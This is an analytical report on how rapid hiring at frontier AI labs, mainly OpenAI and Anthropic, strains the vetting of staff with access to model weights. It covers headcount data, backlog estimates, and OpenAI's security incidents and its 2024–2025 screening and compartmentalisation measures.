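# Rapid hiring at frontier AI labs and the vetting of their staff

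## What personnel vetting is and how fast hiring can strain it

Personnel vetting is the set of checks an organisation uses to decide whether to trust a person with a given level of access, before hiring them and for as long as they stay. *Employment Screening* (2023), a guide from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes the baseline checks that the British government applies to civil servants, members of the armed forces and contractors. These cover identity, immigration status, at least three years of work history, and any criminal convictions that the law still requires people to disclose. Private companies mostly choose their own checks, within the limits of employment and privacy law.

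Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have had to build up their vetting while growing very fast. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Both have since grown into the thousands. The labs publish little about how they vet people, so any account of how growth affected their vetting rests partly on a few public cases and partly on how vetting works, and where it fails, in other organisations.

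### What a lab holds and who can reach it

A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in a 2024 report, because they condense large investments in data, algorithms and computing power into something a thief can use directly. The weights of an unreleased model are even more sensitive, since rivals have not yet been able to study even its answers. A lab also holds its training methods, which include source code, records of failed experiments and the small adjustments that make a large training run work. A thief would struggle to take all of that at once, but a researcher can leave with much of it in memory.

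VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it did not distribute the weights of its best models beyond itself and its partner Microsoft. Other companies used those models through an API, an interface that returns a model's answers without sharing its files. An outsider who wants the weights has to break in or get help from someone with access. The RAND report identifies 38 ways of attacking them, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also estimates which attacks are feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

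Some employees have no need to break in. They hold privileged access, meaning access that lets a person read, copy or change the most sensitive assets, because they train the models or keep them running. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, point to further advantages that are easy to overlook: insiders understand the organisation and its security arrangements, and they have authority over other people. (Paul Martin once headed the British agency that became NPSA, so his account and NPSA's come from much the same school.)

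### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors. NPSA uses the word only for people who abuse that access or intend to, but vetting has to start with everyone who will have access, because nobody knows at the time of hiring who will abuse it. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm, whether intentionally, under pressure or through carelessness.

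A malicious insider does harm deliberately, for example an engineer who copies weights to sell them or takes a training method to the next employer. A coerced insider may do the same because someone is using a debt, a secret or a relative to pressure them. A careless insider means no harm but puts a confidential file on a personal laptop to finish work at home, or tells a friendly stranger at a conference too much. Martin and Mercer treat intention and outside influence as two separate scales, which lets them describe people whose situation changes gradually. Someone might begin by answering a flattering consultant's questions, accept money for the next answer, and discover later that refusing is no longer safe. They think insiders can do the most damage when a capable outside group, such as a foreign state or a criminal organisation, recruits and directs them.

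Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the malicious insiders in its collection (14.0%), and that 238 (21.3%) had colluded with someone outside. Only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, which doesn't fit the common picture of the insider as an angry employee whom any alert manager would notice. However, these are only the cases that came to light, and well-run spies are the least likely to be among them. Some grievances may also have gone unrecorded.

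Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their employer after they joined, and that fewer took the job already intending harm. This limits what pre-employment screening, the part of vetting done before a person starts, can achieve, however carefully an employer does it.

### Checks before the first day

NPSA advises employers to confirm an applicant's identity before going any further, because every later check depends on having the right name. An employer can examine a passport and compare the photograph with the person holding it. This catches crude forgeries and impostors, but often only an expert will spot a sophisticated fake. The alternative is to search databases for the records a real person accumulates, such as addresses, credit and voter registration. A long and varied history suggests that the identity is genuine, but it does not show that the identity belongs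 to the applicant, so the employer still has to question the applicant about what the search found. A sparse history could mean that the identity is invented or that the applicant is, for example, a graduate who has just moved to the country.

An employer might hope to learn about an applicant's character from their work history. NPSA recommends confirming at least three years of it, ideally across two employers, and contacting those employers without relying on the phone number the applicant supplied. This check can expose an invented job or a concealed dismissal. However, references have become less informative. Former employers worry about being sued, so they tend to confirm only dates and a job title, and they often give no reference at all when they expect a dispute. An engineer who left under suspicion may therefore have the same brief reference as one who left in good standing.

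A criminal record check covers less than its reputation suggests. The cheapest version in Britain is a form on which applicants declare their own convictions, which an employer can verify only by requesting an official certificate. The basic certificate omits convictions that have lapsed with time. Other countries define offences differently, and some erase old ones from the record. Even a complete record covers only conduct that ended in a conviction. A clean record gives almost no indication of how a researcher will act if a rival approaches them two years later, or if they run into debt in the meantime.

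Conflicts of interest and foreign ties take more judgement to assess. Company registers can show that an applicant is a director of another firm, and news and social media may reveal an interest the applicant left out, provided the searcher hasn't confused the applicant with a namesake. Credit records can show debts that would make someone easier to bribe or threaten. None of these sources will reveal a private promise of a job abroad. Time spent overseas is particularly hard to check because records may exist only on paper or in a regional office, and local law may keep them closed. NPSA notes that some employers settle for doing the best they can with overseas candidates. It also insists that a missing record should not count against the applicant's honesty. Similarly, having family abroad is not evidence of disloyalty, though it may give a hostile state a way to put pressure on the applicant.

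Psychological testing does not fill the gap. Martin and Mercer cite evidence that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour, but such a small increase is a poor basis for turning down a candidate. An application form that announces the checks may also put off some people who have something to hide, an effect that individual screening results don't show.

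### Checks after hiring

Once a person starts, the employer decides what they can access. This limits the harm a mistaken hire can do but does not help detect one. For AI labs, it may matter more than any background check, because a recruit without access to the weights cannot copy them. Compartmentalisation, which means limiting each project's information to named people who need it, also limits harm in this way. Both controls tend to weaken over time. People change roles and keep their old permissions, which security specialists call privilege creep, and Martin and Mercer add that those who turn against their employer often engineer extra access for themselves. NPSA's *Employment Screening & Vetting* accordingly applies screening to staff who move between roles as well as to newcomers.

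Security training mainly reduces carelessness. It can teach people which files are sensitive, how to recognise an approach from a foreign recruiter, and whom to tell, but it does little to stop a determined thief. Employees are also trained to report what worries them, and many do not. MITRE, an American research organisation, compared employees who reported a set of messages with employees who did not. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* puts the reporting rate for insider-threat incidents at no more than 39%. An employer that relies on these reports should expect to miss more incidents than it hears about.

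Software covers some of what colleagues miss. Data loss prevention tools scan for sensitive files leaving the network, and behaviour analytics tools flag departures from people's normal account use, such as an engineer suddenly downloading a repository unrelated to their work. Misuse of access in the course of ordinary duties is much harder for these tools to detect, and no tool records what a researcher remembers. Continuous vetting, which repeats background checks on existing staff, picks up new convictions, debts or directorships, but not a change in someone's intentions. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of a person going bad.

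When someone leaves, the employer closes their accounts, collects their devices and cancels their passes. This works only if somebody knows every account the person had, which is harder after years of privilege creep. It also comes too late for anything the person copied before giving notice.

### How growth could weaken the chain

Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk weak, so nobody can say how much danger skipping a reference check adds. The ways fast hiring could do damage are easier to describe.

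The simplest way fast hiring strains vetting is by creating a backlog. Universities can take several weeks to confirm a degree, and overseas records often take longer. A screening team that can finish 20 files a week and receives 40 will have 260 people waiting after three months. The company can then delay start dates, reduce the checks or let people begin before the results are in, and a lab competing for scarce researchers has a strong reason to avoid the delay. Outsourcing doesn't remove the pressure, since NPSA warns that competition pushes screening firms to produce results quickly. The business manager often decides what to do about an incomplete file, and is usually the person who needs the vacancy filled. NPSA advises involving security, human resources and, where the law is complicated, a lawyer in difficult cases, but this takes more time from staff who are already overworked.

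Letting people start work before their vetting is complete is respectable practice within limits. NPSA accepts that a business may need someone at once, and suggests checking identity and right to work first, then giving temporary, managed access while the other checks proceed. BS 7858, the British standard for security screening, allows up to 12 weeks after the start date to complete checks covering five years, though NPSA would rather employers finished beforehand. Faster hiring puts more people in that window. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in about a year, or by roughly 38 people a week. If a lab growing at that pace used the full 12 weeks, about 460 people, or 15% of its staff, would be at work with unfinished checks at the end of the year. A company of 3,000 that hired 300 people a year would have about 70. Nothing public shows that OpenAI works this way, but the calculation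 illustrates how a tolerable exception can grow to cover many people, each of whom needs a supervisor with enough time to supervise them.

Those supervisors may be new themselves. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent just over a year at OpenAI during that expansion, left in "the top 30% by tenure", as Willison noted in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), meaning that about seven in ten of his colleagues had arrived after him. Much of keeping secrets safe depends on habit, such as not asking certain questions or forwarding certain documents. Newcomers usually learn these habits from longer-serving colleagues, and where there are few of those, they will copy each other. French-Owen also wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly" (quoted by Tangermann in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*), but he was describing the company in general and not its vetting,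 so the remark is suggestive at most.

Rapid hiring also makes it harder for managers to notice changes in their staff. To notice that someone has become withdrawn, or has started working odd hours on another team's project, a manager has to know what that person was like before. A manager whose team has tripled, or who took it over last month, lacks that knowledge. Detection software similarly needs a baseline of normal behaviour, but new employees have no history, and reorganising teams every few months keeps changing what is normal for everyone else. Without a stable baseline, the software either raises so many alarms that analysts stop reading them or, once they loosen the settings, misses real threats.

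### What growth pays for

A company of 100 people is not a model of security, even if everyone knows each other well. Trust there tends to be personal, and a malicious insider can exploit that. Small firms often lack a security department, and NPSA observes that their owners and managers play a larger part in recruitment, often leading the interviews. Larger firms can have specialists and a written procedure that does not depend on whether the founder liked the candidate. In Britain, an organisation that processes more than 100 eligible criminal record checks a year can also register to handle them itself, while one that processes fewer has to go through an intermediary. Monitoring tools need analysts to read their alerts, and a start-up with a dozen engineers is unlikely to employ any.

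OpenAI said in its October 2023 statement that it was continuing to invest in safeguards against insider threats, the same year its staff doubled. This shows that hiring and security investment can rise together, though a company's description of its own spending is weak evidence about results.

Rapid hiring also need not increase the number of people with access to a lab's most sensitive assets, such as its model weights. If a lab grows from 100 employees to 3,000 but still lets only 50 of them copy the weights, most of the new employees add little to the risk of losing the weights, even if their background checks were hurried. They may still leak plans or lose a laptop. The danger is greatest when access grows as fast as the staff, which will happen if a company starts by giving everyone access to everything and never changes that default.

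A lab can have money for security within weeks of a funding round, but a working security team takes longer to build because its members have to learn the company's systems and gain enough standing to say no to a senior researcher. They are also new hires, often with unusually wide access, and they go through the same vetting queue as everyone else.

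## How fast OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have grown

How long a vetting queue gets depends first on how many people join each week. Journalists published most of the dated headcounts available for OpenAI and Anthropic. The earliest come from Pasricha, who reported in The Information on 2023 hiring at both companies and at Cohere, a smaller developer of language models. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who was at OpenAI in the middle of its expansion, recalled that it grew from 1,000 people to 3,000.

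The most trustworthy figure is Anthropic's own, from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its sale of shares. The filing gives about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so they have good reason to get such numbers right. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) calls the document the most detailed public look yet at the company's business. *Anthropic*, a Contrary Research company profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues, reports a slightly earlier figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

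The evidence for OpenAI's recent headcount is weaker. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relays a March 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times attributed both figures to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Information also gives roughly 4,500, in a chart of OpenAI's leadership last updated on 16 July 2026.

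| Lab | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 1,000 | French-Owen |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 3,000 | French-Owen |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Tetley |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | roughly 4,500 | The Information |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (reported plan) | about 8,000 | Tetley |
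| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | about 950 | Guo and colleagues |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | EconoTimes |
| Cohere | January 2023 | 150 | The Information |
| Cohere | Late 2023 | 275 | The Information |

OpenAI's staff grew twelvefold in just over three years. Anthropic's grew about 62-fold in just under four, from a much smaller start. Anthropic had less than half as many staff as OpenAI at the end of 2023, but it is now the larger of the two if the latest count for each company is right.

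Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are harder to compare with them because both belong to much larger companies that publish headcounts for the whole group. Any figure for either unit alone depends on which engineers one counts.

### Why the counts disagree

Other published counts differ from these, sometimes by a factor of two or more. Revelio Labs, a firm that compiles workforce data, counted 729 Anthropic employees at the end of 2023, compared with Pasricha's figure of 300. It counted 1,341 at the end of 2024, compared with roughly 940 in the prospectus. Its count for June 2026 is 4,747, which fits the prospectus much better.

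Trackers of this kind generally draw on public professional profiles, where people describe their own jobs. Someone who labels data for a lab through an agency may list the lab as their employer, and someone who leaves a lab may not update their profile for months. Revelio's regional breakdown suggests that its data contain errors of this kind. It places 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, compared with $222,000 in North America. These look more like contract workers or mistaken profiles than Anthropic's own staff, although the salaries may be Revelio's estimates.

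Contractors with access to a lab's systems also need vetting, so a payroll figure such as the one in Anthropic's prospectus is probably lower than the number of people the company has to check.

Revelio Labs lists "OpenAI OpCo LLC" with 464 employees in December 2025, about a tenth of the number the Financial Times reported for OpenAI three months later, probably because Revelio counted only people whose profiles it had tied to that one legal entity. Its count for the entity also fell from 467 to 403 during 2024, when OpenAI was growing fast by French-Owen's account.

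Some figures are out of date. The text of the profile by Guo and colleagues lists 1,097 Anthropic employees "as of 2025", while the company facts panel on the same site lists 4,155, presumably because someone updated only one of them. A single undated headcount is therefore of little use for a company growing this fast.

### OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000

To grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 between the Financial Times report on 21 March and the end of December, OpenAI would have to add about 86 people a week. That is more than double the average of 38 a week during the expansion French-Owen described.

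At the end of the year, at least 3,500 of OpenAI's 8,000 employees, or 44%, would have been there for less than ten months. That minimum assumes that nobody leaves. If 10% of the original 4,500 left and OpenAI replaced them, 3,950 employees, or 49%, would be newcomers. The 450 replacements would not raise the headcount, but each would need vetting, and the average number of new hires per week would rise from 86 to about 97.

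The little evidence available suggests that OpenAI fell behind schedule, but this is uncertain. Steady growth would have brought the company to about 5,900 people by 16 July, when The Information still put it at roughly 4,500. If that figure was correct, OpenAI had added almost nobody in four months and would have needed 21 net hires a day for the rest of the year to catch up. However, the Financial Times had published the same round figure in March, and The Information may have reused it when updating the names on its chart.

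Job advertisements give only limited evidence of how fast a lab is growing. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, listed 749 open roles on 21 August 2026. Hiring one person for each would take a company of 4,500 people to about 5,250. But one advertisement can produce many hires. The oldest on the list, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an application security engineer had been open for almost two. It seems unlikely that OpenAI spent 3.2 years looking for one researcher. FirstIn instead says that roles stay open because hiring standards are high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts.

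OpenAI has also grown by buying companies. In March 2026 alone, it agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI agents, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes programming tools. Employees who join this way were screened to the start-up's own standards, if at all, and OpenAI has to decide whether to screen them itself.

### How a backlog builds

Suppose a lab hires 84 people a week, or 12 a day, and its screening team can clear 60 files a week. The clearance rate and the resulting queue are hypothetical, since OpenAI has published nothing about how many files its screeners handle. The backlog grows by 24 files a week, so after *t* weeks it is 24*t* files. If the team takes files in order, a person who joins then will wait 24*t*/60, or 0.4*t*, weeks.

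The backlog hardly matters in the fifth week, when the wait is two weeks. By week 12 there are 288 unfinished files and the wait is close to five weeks. By week 30 there are 720, and a new arrival will wait 12 weeks, the full period that BS 7858 allows. If the lab keeps hiring at this rate for 40 weeks, about the length of OpenAI's plan, it ends with 960 people whose vetting is incomplete, or 12% of the staff in a company of 8,000.

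To clear the backlog, the lab would have to vet files faster than new ones arrive. If it raised its capacity to 84 files a week in week 12, the queue would stay at 288 for as long as hiring continued. To clear the queue within another 12 weeks, the team would have to finish 108 files a week, 80% more than it could at the start. If the lab paused recruitment instead, the original team would get through the 288 files in about five weeks.

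The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A team that could clear 80 files a week would have a backlog of only 160 after 40 weeks, and a new arrival would wait two weeks. If replacing leavers raised the intake to 97 a week, the original team would be 1,480 files behind after the same period. A lab could also clear people with privileged access first, so a long queue might contain few people who could do serious damage.

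### Anthropic's slowdown and what followed

Guo and colleagues report that in November 2024 Amodei said Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, then intentionally slowed its hiring to maintain quality. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. He added that Anthropic had concentrated on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. He did not mention security there, but slower hiring would also have given screeners and managers more time.

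Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. That is consistent with a pause in hiring, though two rounded figures a few weeks apart can't prove one. The slowdown did not last. In September 2025 the company announced that it would triple its international workforce, recruiting in India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Europe, where its screeners would have to deal with foreign records. In October 2026 it published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Citing that study, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) that the company had tripled in size within a year.

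If Anthropic's staff tripled to reach 5,300, it had about 1,770 employees in September 2025. It added an average of about 12 people a week during 2024. On that estimate, it then added about 21 a week in the first nine months of 2025 and about 68 a week over the following year. Percentage growth was slower in those nine months than in 2024, when the staff roughly tripled, because their pace would multiply it by 2.3 in a year. But a screening team's workload depends on the number of people hired, which rose throughout.

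Revelio Labs' series has no dip either, with 152 additions in the third quarter of 2024, 163 in the fourth and 270 in the first quarter of 2025. These quarterly changes have limited reliability, because Revelio's total for the end of 2024 was more than 40% too high. New job postings, which Revelio counts separately, rose from 158 a month in 2024 to 197 in 2025 and 422 in the first half of 2026.

The hiring pace that OpenAI reportedly planned for 2026 is plausible, because Anthropic came fairly close to it. Anthropic added roughly 3,500 people in twelve months, while OpenAI planned to add about as many in a little over nine months.

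As a result, at least 4,360 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff, or 82%, joined after the end of 2024. The share is higher if any of the earlier staff have left. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the median length of service at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is an outsider's estimate, but the growth reported in the prospectus makes it plausible. A company growing at a constant percentage rate from 940 to 5,300 over 21 months would double in a little over eight months, so half its final staff would have joined within that time. Kedrosky also argues, without giving figures, that early employees may have received their shares at much lower prices than recent ones did. If he is right, people doing similar work could have very different fortunes, which could cause resentment.

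### Which jobs are growing

The newcomers' roles matter as much as their number. A salesperson needs to know about customers, prices and forthcoming products, but doesn't need access to the model weights. OpenAI's planned hires were to work mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Tetley. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connects the plan with a push to sell to businesses, after card payment data suggested that OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic. Nobody has published how the 3,500 jobs would be divided among these areas, so it is unknown how many of the new staff would work close to the weights.

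Technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff, according to *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company put this down to the natural growth of its business departments and to coding tools that let non-technical employees build software themselves. If the fall took place over the year in which the company tripled, the technical staff still grew to about 2.75 times its earlier size, or nearly 3,000 people. Many of them will have no access to model weights, but most people with privileged access come from this group.

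(Revelio's breakdown is quite different, with 29% of Anthropic's staff in engineering and 36% in sales and marketing. It may file researchers and other technical staff under different headings. Anthropic's study used the company's own employment records, which makes it the better guide.)

Technical recruits have also become more experienced. Junior people made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. An engineer with fifteen years of experience gives screeners more history to check, but is also more likely than a junior one to come from a competitor, to have obligations to former colleagues or investors, and to receive wide access soon after arriving because the company hired them to run something.

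More senior staff may lack the time to supervise newcomers. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By August 2026, the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Time in meetings per person rose by 20% in a year. That leaves managers less attention for new colleagues. Running several agents at once from one account may also obscure the baseline of normal activity that monitoring software relies on.

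AI has also reduced some of the hiring. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of it. Support departments such as human resources normally grow with the rest of a company, but Anthropic has kept its clerical staff small as it expanded, with the help of AI assistants, automated reviews and outside firms that handle routine requests. If that staff includes the people who process background checks, Anthropic's ability to clear files depends heavily on how much of the work software and outside firms can do well.

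## OpenAI: internal warnings, closer screening and restricted projects

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI checks its staff comes from former employees and from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. This account begins with a break-in early in 2023, when the company had about 375 staff.

### The 2023 forum intrusion

In July 2024, The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems more than a year earlier and stolen details about the design of its technology. According to the article, reprinted by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the theft did not include model weights.

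This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said executives told employees about it at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, but decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person who was not working for another country, so they did not treat the theft as a matter of national security. OpenAI later acknowledged the breach, telling Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the underlying security problem.

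The executives' reasoning about the FBI has a weak point, because a private individual can sell stolen information to a government, and a company would struggle to rule out hidden ties between the two. The FBI might have known more about the hacker, but OpenAI would have had to contact the bureau to find out.

Better background checks would probably not have prevented the theft, since OpenAI's statement points to a security flaw and nobody has suggested that an employee helped the hacker. The incident matters for vetting because employees were discussing design details in a forum their colleagues could read, so a malicious employee could have taken the same material without hacking anything.

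Some employees feared at the time that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology too, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI was treating security.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing future AI from causing serious harm. After the breach, he sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He has also said that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect key secrets if foreign actors infiltrated the company, a warning that applies to insiders as much as hackers.

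*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Aschenbrenner's account of what followed. Human resources staff told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. Before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him at length about his views on safety and security. It also asked about the loyalty of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and about what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

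OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, together with Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo cited one unnamed person, who said the company had fired both men for allegedly leaking information. The reporters could not establish what the two had leaked. Fortune (2024) says Aschenbrenner allegedly leaked information to journalists, but he says he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier. He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired and not just warned.

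OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

OpenAI may have had a real leak to act on and punished it more severely because Aschenbrenner had gone over his managers' heads. Izmailov's case weakly supports the company's version, because he was fired over an alleged leak at the same time and nobody has reported that he wrote a memo about security. But he too had worked on safety, so his dismissal doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's view that the motive was political. The written warning, if OpenAI released it, would at least show what the company had objected to.

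The objection that human resources reportedly made may have been reasonable, since a memo about Chinese espionage can easily cast suspicion on innocent Chinese colleagues. Outsiders can't judge whether this memo did so unless they see its text. But if OpenAI did punish an employee for taking a security concern to the board, it gave his colleagues a reason not to report similar concerns, and employers depend on such reports to catch insider threats.

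### Closer screening in 2024

By June 2024, OpenAI was apparently paying more attention to the threat Aschenbrenner had described. That month, the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other firms had begun to screen employees and potential hires more closely. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources who worked directly with the companies. The sources said the firms feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to access intellectual property and corporate data. The venture capital firm Sequoia had also encouraged some of the companies it invested in to do more vetting.

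Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data analytics contractor Palantir, shared these fears, calling Chinese spying on American technology companies "a huge problem". H.R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, said the threat from Chinese intelligence agencies was "absolutely real", though he advises companies on foreign espionage and so has a professional interest in their taking it seriously. A few months later, OpenAI reported an attempt against its own staff. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) describes how a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and sent support emails with malware attached. The malware could have let the group take screenshots and copy data, but OpenAI's existing controls stopped the emails before they reached staff inboxes.

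Neither company explained what closer screening involved. Saxena, writing for Asia Financial, describes one service that was on the market, from Strider Technologies. Strider collects data on the methods foreign agencies use to target companies, such as Chinese "talent plans" that recruit scientists and engineers with high pay. Its software uses this data to flag people who need further screening. Nothing public shows that OpenAI bought the service.

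Flags of this kind provide little information about the person. One security analyst argued that just keeping up ties to certain countries could leave someone open to exploitation, even if they meant the company no harm. That description fits many AI researchers, since according to the Times China produces almost half of the world's best. Suppose the software flags 400 of 1,000 recruits, and one of the 1,000 would actually pass secrets to a foreign state. Even if that person is among those flagged, the other 399 flags are false alarms. If each flag takes two days to investigate, all 400 take 800 days. At OpenAI's earlier pace of 38 hires a week, 1,000 recruits arrive every six months, so the company would need about seven full-time screeners for the flags alone. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates how closer screening and faster hiring compete for the same staff.

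Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to reject applicants because of their nationality, so it could not avoid screening by turning down applicants from China. Its head of security, Matt Knight, did not seem to want to turn them down. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," he told the Times, adding that this brought risks the company had to work out. The Financial Times raised the concern that closer screening could feed xenophobia in an industry that employs many people of Asian ancestry.

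### The 2025 overhaul

The fullest account of OpenAI's security measures appeared in the Financial Times in July 2025 and relied on several unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises its report that OpenAI had tightened control of sensitive information and was vetting staff more thoroughly. OpenAI had also restricted access to individual projects, installed fingerprint scanners at the entrances to sensitive areas and cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks. Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at Palantir, had joined as chief information security officer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, had joined the board in 2024.

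The enhanced vetting matters most here, but it is the measure we know least about. In the parts of the Financial Times report that other outlets relayed, the sources did not say which checks OpenAI had added, whether it applied them to existing staff or how many applicants it had turned down. They said more about the measures that limit what people can do once they are inside the company.

A fingerprint scanner ties entry to a particular person, whereas an employee can lend or lose a badge, but the scanner doesn't stop someone who is entitled to be in the room. The "deny-by-default" network policy does more against insiders. Internal systems have no connection to the internet unless someone explicitly approves it. An engineer who wanted to upload model weights to a private account would need an approved connection, and asking for one would attract attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping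 up security* describes the policy as a way to protect the weights. The policy offers much less protection for training methods that a researcher has memorised.

OpenAI called its system of project-by-project access "information tenting". The best-known example is o1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering, which was codenamed "Strawberry" during development. OpenAI cleared particular employees for the project, or "read them in", a phrase borrowed from intelligence agencies. Only these employees could see its code and data. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only cleared employees could discuss the project in shared office space. A researcher who wanted to talk about o1 over lunch therefore had to know whether everyone within earshot had clearance.

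Some staff found this hard to work under. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Suppose an engineer has to reserve machines for a training run. The engineer needs to know how much memory the run will use, but not how the training method works. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the project's staff can either tell the engineer everything or leave them to guess. Guessing wastes time, and SiliconANGLE reports that compartmentalisation slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. Telling the engineer everything weakens security, because each such exception adds someone who knows the whole project.

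OpenAI later eased the rule. The same person said that more people were getting access to the parts of a project they needed without seeing the rest. This is more secure and more practical, but it takes more administration. If 200 people work on a project with ten separate parts, someone has to make up to 2,000 access decisions instead of 200, and revisit them whenever people change roles.

Tenting can also make an insider either harder or easier to notice. Colleagues who don't know what someone is working on cannot easily tell that an odd request is unrelated to it. But a question about o1 from someone without clearance would stand out, whereas in an open company it would seem like ordinary curiosity.

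In an undated statement of its security policy for foreign partnerships, *OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models. Nobody may have this access without the company's direct approval, and OpenAI says it uses monitoring, audits and its own models to enforce this. The statement's section on personnel does not mention background checks.

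### Espionage, DeepSeek or growth?

People who spoke to the Financial Times said that foreign espionage was the main reason for the overhaul, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek accelerated it by releasing a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had improperly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek has not commented. A person close to the security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

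The overhaul began before DeepSeek's model came out, so the model cannot have prompted it. McKay dates the first changes to summer 2024, about half a year before the release, and the reports of closer screening are from June of that year. Distillation is also a poor reason for vetting employees more thoroughly, because a company that distils a model needs only its answers, which it can get as a customer. Fingerprint scanners and background checks do not prevent that, although OpenAI did add other safeguards against distillation. A more plausible explanation is that DeepSeek's success made managers take the theft of secrets more seriously in general, and gave the security team the support it needed for measures it already wanted.

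OpenAI's official explanation was vaguer. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy because it wanted to lead the industry, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. OpenAI also denied responding to any single incident, according to Design & Reuse. The denial is compatible with the anonymous accounts, since an overhaul already under way could have sped up after January 2025.

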